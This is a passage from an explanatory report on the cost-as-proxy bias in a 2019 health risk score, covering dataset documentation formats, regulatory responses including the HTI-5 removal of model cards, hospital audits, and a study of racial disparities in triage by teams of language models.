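But it also appears to contain a mistake. The answer to a question about excluded patients gives the entry criteria for a separate study, which used MIMIC-IV to examine patients whose breathing tubes had been removed. A reader could wrongly conclude that MIMIC-III excludes everyone who doesn't meet those criteria. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that a dataset's owners verify the answers, which could catch errors like this one.

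The team left the labeling section for MIMIC-III blank because the dataset has no labels. Health records often lack them, as would a table of insurance claims. The insurer could complete an accurate Healthsheet without mentioning that a developer would later use cost as a measure of need. To record that choice, the developer would have to complete a Healthsheet for its own labeled version of the data.

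### The STANDING Together recommendations

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, an international group called STANDING Together published 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI. The group drew many of these recommendations from *Datasheets for Datasets* and the Healthsheet, and Rostamzadeh was one of its members.

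Creators should report how many people's race is recorded as "unknown" or "other", explain any merging of categories, and describe how missing data differ between groups. They should also point out labels with a high risk of bias, including proxies. The explanation of this item gives the cost of care as an example of a proxy for the need for care.

Users should name in advance the groups that a model might serve badly, report its performance for each, and look for problems in other groups too. They should also explain how the dataset's purpose differs from the model's. A developer using claims data, for example, would write that clerks created the data to get bills paid, while the model is supposed to find patients who need help.

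The group reached these recommendations through a Delphi process, in which participants vote on a draft over several rounds and the organizers revise it in between. The first online round had 194 participants, the second 106 and the third 71. Then 26 people discussed and voted on each item at a two-day meeting. Online participants removed no items, which isn't surprising, because removal required the support of at least 75 percent of voters. Those at the meeting removed three items and added one.

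This process is a reasonable way to find out what experts want to know about a dataset, but it doesn't test whether providing the information changes anyone's decisions. The group acknowledges that tired participants may have accepted most items without much thought.

### The labeling questions applied to the 2019 score

The Healthsheet didn't exist when Obermeyer and colleagues studied the commercial risk score, but their article contains answers to many of the Healthsheet's questions about labeling. The table gives the answers the manufacturer could have written.

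| Labeling question | Answer for the 2019 score |
|---|---|
| What is the label? | Total medical cost in the following year |
| Who assigned it? | The manufacturer, using payments recorded in claims |
| Is it a gold standard or a proxy? | A proxy, if the score is supposed to measure health need |
| How did the creators define it? | All medical spending, added up for each patient |
| Which data did they use to compute it? | Insurance claims |
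| What share of the data has a gold standard label? | None, if the goal is to measure health need |
| How many people labeled each patient, and did they agree? | Not applicable, because the label is a sum |

The first answer alone would have let a hospital see that the tool predicted cost.

The answer to the third question depends on what the manufacturer thought it was predicting. If it described the task as predicting cost, it could have called the label a gold standard, because claims record cost directly, and then answered the sixth question with "100 percent". Both answers would have been honest but would have made the label look better than it was. The Healthsheet has no question about which quantity a proxy stands for, so a reader would have to compare the label with the tool's stated purpose to notice the problem.

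None of the Healthsheet's labeling questions is about whether cost has the same relationship to illness in Black and white patients. Some of its other questions come closer, such as whether users should be wary of "specific proxies or associations" in connection with demographic groups, and whether a future user needs to know anything to avoid treating a group unfairly. But a manufacturer could have warned users about the cost label only if it had already known about the problem.

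The Healthsheet article also proposes asking whether results differ between demographic groups, although the questionnaire in its appendix omits this question. The answer could have been misleading, because a manufacturer that checked its predictions against cost could have truthfully reported finding little difference.

The STANDING Together recommendations would have done better at catching the flawed label, because they name cost as a risky proxy. But they were written with knowledge of the 2019 study, which they cite. It is much harder to write a question that catches a bad proxy nobody has discovered yet. The recommendation to report performance by group also doesn't specify which outcome to use, so a developer could follow it by comparing predicted cost with actual cost.

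A more direct question would be whether Black and white patients who are equally ill have the same average value of the label. With C for cost and H for the number of chronic conditions, the condition is

E[C | H, Black] = E[C | H, white].

Finding out whether equally sick patients of different races have different costs requires a calculation on linked records of cost, illness and race, like the one Obermeyer's team used to find the $1,801 gap. A description of the dataset's columns can't show this.

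The manufacturer later repeated the team's analysis on its own data, so it probably had, or could have got, enough information to run a similar test earlier. The best argument for adding such a question to a questionnaire is that it could have prompted the manufacturer to run that test, perhaps without needing any new data. But a small company without data on race couldn't answer the question, and a buyer should treat the blank answer as a warning.

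### An experiment with engineers

The most direct evidence that documentation affects behavior comes from an experiment that Boyd reported in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), and published as a paper in 2021. Boyd gave machine learning engineers a facial recognition problem and a sample of unfamiliar training data, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. According to course slides by Mishra, 23 engineers took part, and all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it.

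Boyd distinguished three steps in dealing with an ethical problem: noticing it, working out the details, and deciding what to do. Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied heavily on the datasheet when working out the details.

This result supports the idea behind datasheets, but the sample was small and the data were about faces. An engineer who sees a set of photographs may already suspect that some groups are missing, while a column of dollar amounts gives less reason for suspicion. Thinking aloud may also have made the engineers more reflective than they would be at work.

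Boyd's main finding concerns what the engineers noticed, and noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that a finished model will be any fairer.

### Hardly any health datasets have one

Heinke and colleagues searched for completed documents in five formats: the Datasheet, the Healthsheet, the Dataset Nutrition Label (modeled on food labels), the Data Card (a structured summary), and what they call Accountability Documentation (a set of three documents based on software development).

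| Format | Length | Completed documents found | For health datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 56 questions | 176 | 11 |
| Data Card | 15 themes | 55 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 51 questions | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 83 questions | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability Documentation | 3 documents | 0 | 0 |

The article gives a total of 260, although these counts add up to 257. Only 18 of the documents described health datasets. Researchers cite the formats much more often than they use them. The team analyzed 1,332 publications that cited *Datasheets for Datasets*, and only 64, or 4.8 percent, contained or mentioned a datasheet.

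These figures are probably too low for today. The team collected the citations in March 2024 and searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, that September, and it couldn't count documents that companies or hospitals keep private. But the numbers would have to be many times higher before a researcher could expect a health dataset to come with a Healthsheet.

The Healthsheet also covers only part of what the STANDING Together group recommends. Heinke and colleagues divided those recommendations into 51 pieces of information and found 29 of them in the Healthsheet, more than in any of the other four formats. Thirteen were in none of the five, including the one most relevant to the 2019 score, a description of the bias that labeling might introduce.

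The same team surveyed 29 people who create or use health data about the formats. Data users called a format useful or very useful in 37 of 45 ratings, including every rating of the Healthsheet. However, the sample was small, and the team recruited partly through its own project and the program that project belongs to. Some participants complained that the Healthsheet lacked information on ethical approval and consent. It contains questions on both, which they may have overlooked among the other 81.

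There are also many competing formats. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications and identified 51 tools for documenting datasets, 31 of them from 2022 to 2024. For 30 of the tools, the publications did not mention involving users or other affected people in the design. Only 10 teams involved such people, and only 2 built their input into the tool.

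The review found that most teams offered little evidence that their tools worked as intended. The teams also disagreed about what the tools were for. Some wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices, others wanted users to be able to inspect the data, and others wanted to repair poorly kept records. A long list of open questions may help creators reflect, but it would annoy an analyst who only wants to know what a column means.

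### Why people don't fill them in

The most obvious reason is the amount of work involved. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite an estimate of 6 to 24 hours to create a template for a FactSheet, another documentation format. The Healthsheet for AI-READI took much longer. Part of the work is finding colleagues who know the answers. For example, the person completing the form may not be allowed to see the payroll records that show how much the labelers earned.

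Other questions require judgments that engineers may not feel qualified to make, such as whether a dataset could lead to unfair treatment. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite research in which practitioners struggled to see how the questions related to responsible AI and to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who answered questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The study describes their existing documentation as "largely ad hoc and myopic".

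People who document datasets also tend to fill in the easy parts. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite studies of dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and at a major machine learning conference. The people who wrote these descriptions gave much more detail about the structure of the data than about social or ethical questions, which they often left blank.

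Creators get little in return for documenting their datasets. One expert told Rostamzadeh and colleagues that there were no good incentives to give people credit for datasheets, and another said that employers value publications more than shared data. But good documentation can save time later. One expert, who received about ten emails a day asking where to find information in a dataset, expected to save time by putting the answers in one place. This mostly benefits people who share their data widely, so a company that sells a risk score without sharing its data would gain much less.

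Some owners also have a reason to hide flaws. If two companies sell similar risk scores and only one admits that its label is a poor measure of need, buyers may choose the other. The STANDING Together group wants people to treat an honest account of limitations as a strength and missing information as a limitation. That would remove the advantage of hiding flaws, but only if buyers and journal editors acted this way.

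Even good documentation becomes outdated when a dataset changes. The Floodlight dataset of smartphone tests constantly receives new entries, and other researchers may create labeled versions that the original team never sees. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want creators to update Healthsheets continually and hope that the research community will document widely used new versions, which would again depend on volunteers. Corrections also don't always reach users. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues mention a case in which researchers were still citing falsified clinical trial data approvingly eleven years after its retraction.

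### Requirements for institutions

One of the experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed said that getting people to fill in the questionnaire would take a reward or a penalty. Institutions could refuse to accept data without documentation, or universities could give credit for shared datasets when deciding on promotions. Heinke and colleagues want funders, data repositories and journals to issue clear guidelines. The STANDING Together group wants funders to pay for the extra work, which small teams may otherwise be unable to afford.

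Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that responsibility should lie with institutions instead of individuals. This makes sense for health data, because an analyst can't describe how clerks recorded race if nobody documented the process, but the hospital can require its registration department to document it. A requirement could also produce 83 hurried answers that nobody checks, so it would work better if someone outside the team verified at least the most important ones.

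The two reviews differ on what to do next. Heinke and colleagues call for a standard approach for health datasets, which could mean a new format, while Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers to stop designing tools for now and study why people don't use the existing ones. The second view seems more persuasive because 51 tools already exist, and the search for documents made with five of the best known found them for so few health datasets. Adding the 22 missing pieces of information to the Healthsheet would bring it into line with the STANDING Together recommendations without creating another tool, but it would also lengthen an already long questionnaire.

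### What software can fill in

Automation could reduce the work of documenting a dataset. Of the 51 tools in the review, 25 are manual, 17 are partly automated and 9 are fully automated. A program can count patients, calculate the share of missing entries for each racial group and repeat both whenever the data change. One tool can analyze a new document in about a minute, according to its creators.

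Gebru and colleagues advised against automating their questionnaire because they wanted dataset creators to think about their choices. That is a good reason to keep people involved in questions about purpose and labels, but software can still do the counting. It can calculate that race is missing for 5 percent of patients, but it can't determine whether clerks guessed the race of the other 95 percent. Someone also has to check the software's output, since tools that use language models can make up plausible answers.

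A program could also compare average costs for Black and white patients with the same number of conditions, and add the result to the document automatically. For the 2019 score, this comparison would have been more useful than any written answer. But a person would still have to decide how to measure illness. A program that used past spending would compare patients who had cost the same, and could miss most of the difference in costs between equally sick Black and white patients.

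## What developers, hospitals and regulators have done since 2019

After the 2019 study, regulators and senators demanded explanations, and the company that sold the risk score tested a different label. The US government later required many software companies to describe their predictive tools, but that requirement is due to end on December 28, 2026. There is little public evidence that hospitals received a corrected version of the score.

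### Optum's defense of its score

Obermeyer and colleagues didn't name the algorithm's manufacturer in *Science*, but news reports soon identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. The product was called Impact Pro, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

Optum repeated the researchers' analysis and got the same results, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), but still called their conclusions "misleading". In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model predicted cost well and said health systems should choose patients using many pieces of information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth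 also said that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

The point about accuracy doesn't address the criticism that cost is a poor measure of need. The point about other information is more serious, because a biased score might do little harm if doctors corrected its mistakes. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at IDC Health Insights, made a similar argument in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. She noted that the study covered one academic medical center and said that good practice usually involves more than cost.

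Doctors at that center did review patients, however, and the people who enrolled were hardly sicker than a random selection of patients with similar scores. Other hospitals may have done better, but Optum's statements included no figures on whom its customers enrolled.

Optum's defense also placed much of the responsibility on hospitals. Hospitals could decide how much weight to give a score, but only Optum could change what the score predicted, and Optum didn't control enrollment. Each side could therefore reasonably expect the other to check for bias.

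### Demands from New York and the Senate

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to stop using Impact Pro unless it could show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory. They wrote that the algorithm's results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

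The letter didn't specify which outcome to use for this test. But it said the program underestimated Black patients' health needs, so the regulators presumably wanted a comparison with illness rather than cost.

In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, to the agency that runs Medicare, and to five large health companies, including UnitedHealth. In the letters, which Wyden's office describes in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, the senators asked the companies which algorithms they used and how they prevented bias, and asked the commission to commit to an investigation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*, they also asked whether insurers routinely audited their tools and whether Medicare required hospitals and health plans to submit data on the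 algorithms they used.

At a Senate hearing in February 2024, Obermeyer said he believed the letters to insurers had had a great impact, but gave no examples. Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, said that the flawed tool had come into general use because "there was nobody watching", and that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still did not oversee how insurers and health systems used such technology. Neither mentioned the outcome of New York's demand.

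Wyden used the hearing to promote his Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill he and Booker first introduced in 2019 that had still not become law five years later. It would require health systems to regularly assess whether their AI tools work as intended and whether they perpetuate harmful bias.

### No sign of a corrected product

Optum and Obermeyer's team built a better version of the score. Obermeyer worked on it without pay, and the new label greatly reduced the racial gap in illness. According to a November 2019 news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2019), Optum hadn't commented on whether it would add the changes to its product. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer later said the revised version predicted several measures of health need, but he didn't mention it being sold or released to hospitals.

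In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer said that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". His team had studied tools from several companies, so it's unclear whether Impact Pro was among those still in use. His statement suggests that publicity and a fairly simple remedy had not been enough to change the industry. One reason may be that hospitals with risk-based contracts still want to know what their patients will cost. A company could sell a separate score for health need, but only if hospitals asked for one or the company expected them to pay for it.

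Optum now uses AI much more widely. Its chief executive, Patrick Conway, said in KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026) that an internal board reviews each technology and puts quality of care and patient safety first. He said software may approve a treatment automatically, but a clinician must make the final decision to refuse one or redirect the patient's care.

This rule would not have prevented the bias in the 2019 study, because a patient with a low risk score doesn't receive a refusal that a clinician could review. If Denise Carter's score had put her in the bottom half of the ranking, the program would never have considered her, and neither she nor her doctor would have known there was a decision to question.

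The interviewer also asked Conway what systems Optum used to find patients for its coordinated care, which covers about 20 million people. Conway said the systems were improving and gave the example of matching patients who need appointments with available clinicians. He did not say which outcome the systems predicted.

### What buyers could demand

Obermeyer argued in his testimony that Medicare and other public programs should use their buying power to get better tools. Developers would have to disclose what their algorithms predict. They could not market a prediction of cost as a measure of "health risks" or "health needs", which he said many were doing. The predictions would then be tested on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Programs would pay according to how much a tool improved patients' health or reduced costs.

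He compared this to drug regulation, which requires a company to name the main outcome its drug is supposed to improve and then test the drug against it. The buyer wouldn't have to examine the algorithm's inputs or understand how it works, so developers could keep their trade secrets.

The proposal has one gap, because Optum could have truthfully labeled its score "predicted medical cost" and passed a test of accuracy for Black and white patients. The label would have helped only if a hospital had then asked whether cost was the right basis for choosing patients. Buyers therefore need to name the outcome they want before looking at products, and require a test against that outcome.

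Independent testing also requires data that many developers don't have. Dandelion Health, which Obermeyer co-founded, lets developers upload an algorithm and get a free report on how it performs for different racial, age and income groups. Charitable foundations pay for the service. Obermeyer has an interest in promoting the service, but it would be useful to a small company without its own race data.

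### An audit at UC Davis

Health systems can also audit the scores they build themselves. UC Davis Health in California developed a model to find patients who might benefit from care management before they needed emergency or hospital care. UC Davis Health (2025) calls the approach BE-FAIR (Bias-reduction and Equity Framework for Assessing, Implementing, and Redesigning).

After a year of use, the UC Davis Health team found that its model predicted too few hospitalizations for African American and Hispanic patients, and adjusted it, according to This Week Health's *UC Davis Health Unveils AI Model to Improve Care and Equity*. The published study, *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, by Gupta, Sasaki, Crase and others, also reports significant differences for patients from neighborhoods with low scores on an index of living conditions. The model's ability to rank patients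 also varied among demographic groups.

Such an error can change which patients the program considers. Suppose, for example, that the program considers everyone with a predicted hospitalization risk of at least 20 percent. The model predicts a risk of 18 percent for each of 100 Black patients and 22 percent for each of 100 white patients, but 22 patients in each group go to the hospital during the year. The program considers only the white patients, although the two groups had the same actual risk. Raising the Black patients' predictions to 22 percent would correct the error.

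UC Davis could find its model's error by comparing predictions with later hospitalizations for each group. But passing this test would not have shown that the model measured need fairly, just as accurate cost predictions did not show this in the 2019 study.

Hospitalization is probably a better label than total cost for a program meant to prevent hospital stays, but it also depends on access to care and doctors' decisions. If doctors admitted Black patients less readily than equally sick white patients, a model calibrated for admissions would still underestimate Black patients' illness. UC Davis's records could also be missing admissions to other hospitals, and patients of different races might use other hospitals at different rates.

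Gupta and her co-authors conclude that their framework is a practical way to address bias. Their own health system developed both the framework and the model, so an outside evaluation would be useful. Still, the audit led to a change in a working model, and most of the documentation studies report no such change.

In 2019, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani told Nature that audits of algorithms were becoming more common, but were still not common enough. He also thought that auditors should compare algorithms with human decisions before concluding that an algorithm had made things worse. In unpublished analyses of public health, criminal justice and education, his team found that algorithms were biased, but less so than people. A hospital that stops using a biased score would have to choose patients another way, and should test that method too.

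### Teams of language models

Hospitals may soon have to audit systems made of several models. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of language models that discuss an emergency patient and agree on how urgently the patient needs care. Developers often hope that discussion will average out individual models' mistakes.

The researchers took 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV and made several versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of the same model, called agents, assessed each version independently, then exchanged responses over two rounds. A final step combined their answers. One of the decisions was a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

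The team repeated this with five models and four ways of organizing the discussion. In the first, every agent read all the others' answers. In the second, the agents formed a ring and each read its two neighbors' answers. In the third, they formed a chain and each read only the answer before its own. In the fourth, all communication went through a central agent.

Before any discussion, switching the patient's race between white and Black changed the triage level in 6.2 to 10.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. When the level changed, the Black patient usually got the more urgent one. With the Llama model, for example, this happened in 99 of 110 cases. The difference went the other way in the 2019 study, where Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

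After discussion, Black patients still received more urgent triage on average in all 20 combinations of model and team design. For each model, at least one design left the gap unchanged or widened it, but no single design was worst for every model.

The average gaps were small, at most 0.069 of a triage level, which is equivalent to moving about 7 patients in 100 up by one level. The models' other errors were much larger. On 60 cases with a recorded triage level, a single agent was wrong by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels. Unlike random errors, however, the gaps consistently favored the same group, and moving one patient forward in a crowded emergency room makes others wait longer.

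Telling the final step to be fair didn't help, and neither did removing every mention of race from its input. The agents had already chosen triage levels influenced by race, and the final step received only those levels and the accompanying reasoning. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap.

The most successful remedy showed different agents different versions of the same patient and let them discuss the case. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the disparity by 67 to 94 percent in the designs that fully mixed the agents' views. These percentages need careful interpretation because they compare two different measures. For the ordinary teams, the researchers measured the difference between two final decisions. The mixed team made only one final decision per case, so the researchers instead measured the difference between agents who had seen the patient as Black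 and agents who had seen the patient as white.

Removing race before the first agent read the case would also have eliminated the gap in this experiment, because the versions would have been identical. Removing race from real notes is harder, since a patient's language, neighborhood or medical history may also suggest it.

The researchers recommend running the whole system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions. This is a good test for a system that reads clinical notes, because checking each agent separately can miss how the agents behave together. But the test only detects whether a system reacts to the race field, so it would not have revealed the problem with the score in the 2019 study. That tool never used race, and changing Denise's recorded race from Black to white would not have changed her score. To find out whether a system underestimates a group's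 needs, an auditor needs to compare the actual health of patients with the same score.

### The federal model cards

The first broad federal requirement to describe predictive tools came through a program that certifies electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the program. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

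Under a rule called HTI-1, companies whose certified software included a predictive tool had until the end of 2024 to give users 31 pieces of information about it, known as source attributes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to find a plain-language description of the tool in the software or through a link. The description covered the tool's output, its intended use, uses for which it was unsuitable, the data used to train and test it, and whether the tool used demographic data or information about patients' social conditions.

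If the output and intended use of a score like Optum's had been listed side by side, someone on a hospital's purchasing committee might have noticed that it predicted health care costs but was used to identify patients who needed extra care.

Unlike the voluntary formats, the requirement did not leave documentation up to developers, but it had limits. A company could still test its tool's accuracy only against cost. The rule also covered only tools supplied with certified software, so a hospital that bought a score separately might not have received a card.

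### The decision to remove them

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model cards from its certification requirements. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (usually called HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, including the one containing the model cards.

The final rule was much narrower. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) describes this as a significant retreat from the overhaul ONC first proposed. The rule still eliminates model cards, as ONC had proposed, and Pennic (2026) lists this among its main changes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

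ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days later, except for a few amendments that start on January 1, 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the change, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the 31 attributes and a related requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools both end on December 28.

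ONC's reasons, according to Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, which includes savings from many changes unrelated to AI.

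The cards were intended for other readers as well as doctors. Clinicians may rarely read them, and Denise's doctor, already running late, is not going to study a description of training data between patients. A large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, oversee its use and look after safety. In a February letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is apt because a software developer, like a food company, may change its product if it knows that even a few buyers will read the label.

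The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make electronic health record software, was more positive. It said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though it was still evaluating the rule. Its statement did not mention model cards.

According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule applies to them. This weakens the argument that other agencies already cover algorithms.

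### More work for hospitals

A hospital can still ask for the same information in its contract with a software company. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require all 31 attributes before a purchase and with every update, to monitor how each tool performs, and to record how often staff override it. Runquist (2026) gives similar advice to health system leaders in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, which comes with a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as an input.

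This approach is less efficient than a general rule. If 300 hospitals use the same tool, 300 purchasing departments may have to negotiate for a description the company needs to write only once. A large hospital system can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a small clinic often can't. Clinics and hospitals that mainly serve poor patients have little money for negotiating, even though their patients are among those a cost-based score is most likely to underestimate. Runquist proposes a simpler set of steps for them.

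Government monitoring can reveal facts that a hospital or patient would have trouble finding alone. In six states, Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization, in which a company decides whether Medicare will cover a treatment before the patient gets it. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved, for reasons including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

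In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Some of these may have been difficult cases that the software was supposed to pass on, rather than mistakes. The figures combine patients of all races, so to look for racial bias, Medicare would have to calculate approval rates for each racial group before and after the clinicians' review.

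### The rule against discrimination

The discrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, HHS added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI as well as simple formulas and flowcharts. It has three parts:

- A hospital or other covered organization must not discriminate on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
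- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. In October 2026, ONC was still relying on the discrimination rule to justify removing the model cards.

The duty to look for tools depends on their inputs, so it works better for formulas that use race, such as the old kidney equation, than for a cost-based score. A hospital that searched only for tools that used race would have missed the score in the 2019 study. A complete search should still find a score that uses age or sex, as Denise's does, but the hospital might then check it only for bias by age or sex. The general ban on discrimination would apply whether or not the search found the score, but a hospital that never compared its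 Black and white patients' health would have no reason to think it was breaking the rule.

The model cards would have made this search easier, because companies had to disclose whether their tools used demographic data. After December 28, hospitals will have the same legal duty but no federal right to information about a tool's inputs. They can try to get it by contract or from their own technical staff, and what counts as a "reasonable" effort may depend on how much a company is willing to disclose.

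### European requirements

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers of systems it classifies as high-risk. They must document where the training data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how they prepared and labeled the data. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The high-risk category includes emergency triage software and some AI medical devices, but it might not always include scores used to choose patients for care management.

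The Act requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A company that used cost to find patients with complex needs, as in the 2019 case, would have to write down that it was treating cost as a measure of need. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data would not be enough.

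The European Health Data Space, an EU law that came into force in March 2025, sets rules for reusing health records in research and product development. Most of those rules will apply from March 2029. Organizations that hold health data will have to describe their datasets for a public catalogue, and datasets created with public funding will need a label covering their documentation, quality and coverage of the population. These descriptions should help researchers find data that include the groups they want to study, but they can't cover the measures that developers later train their models to predict.
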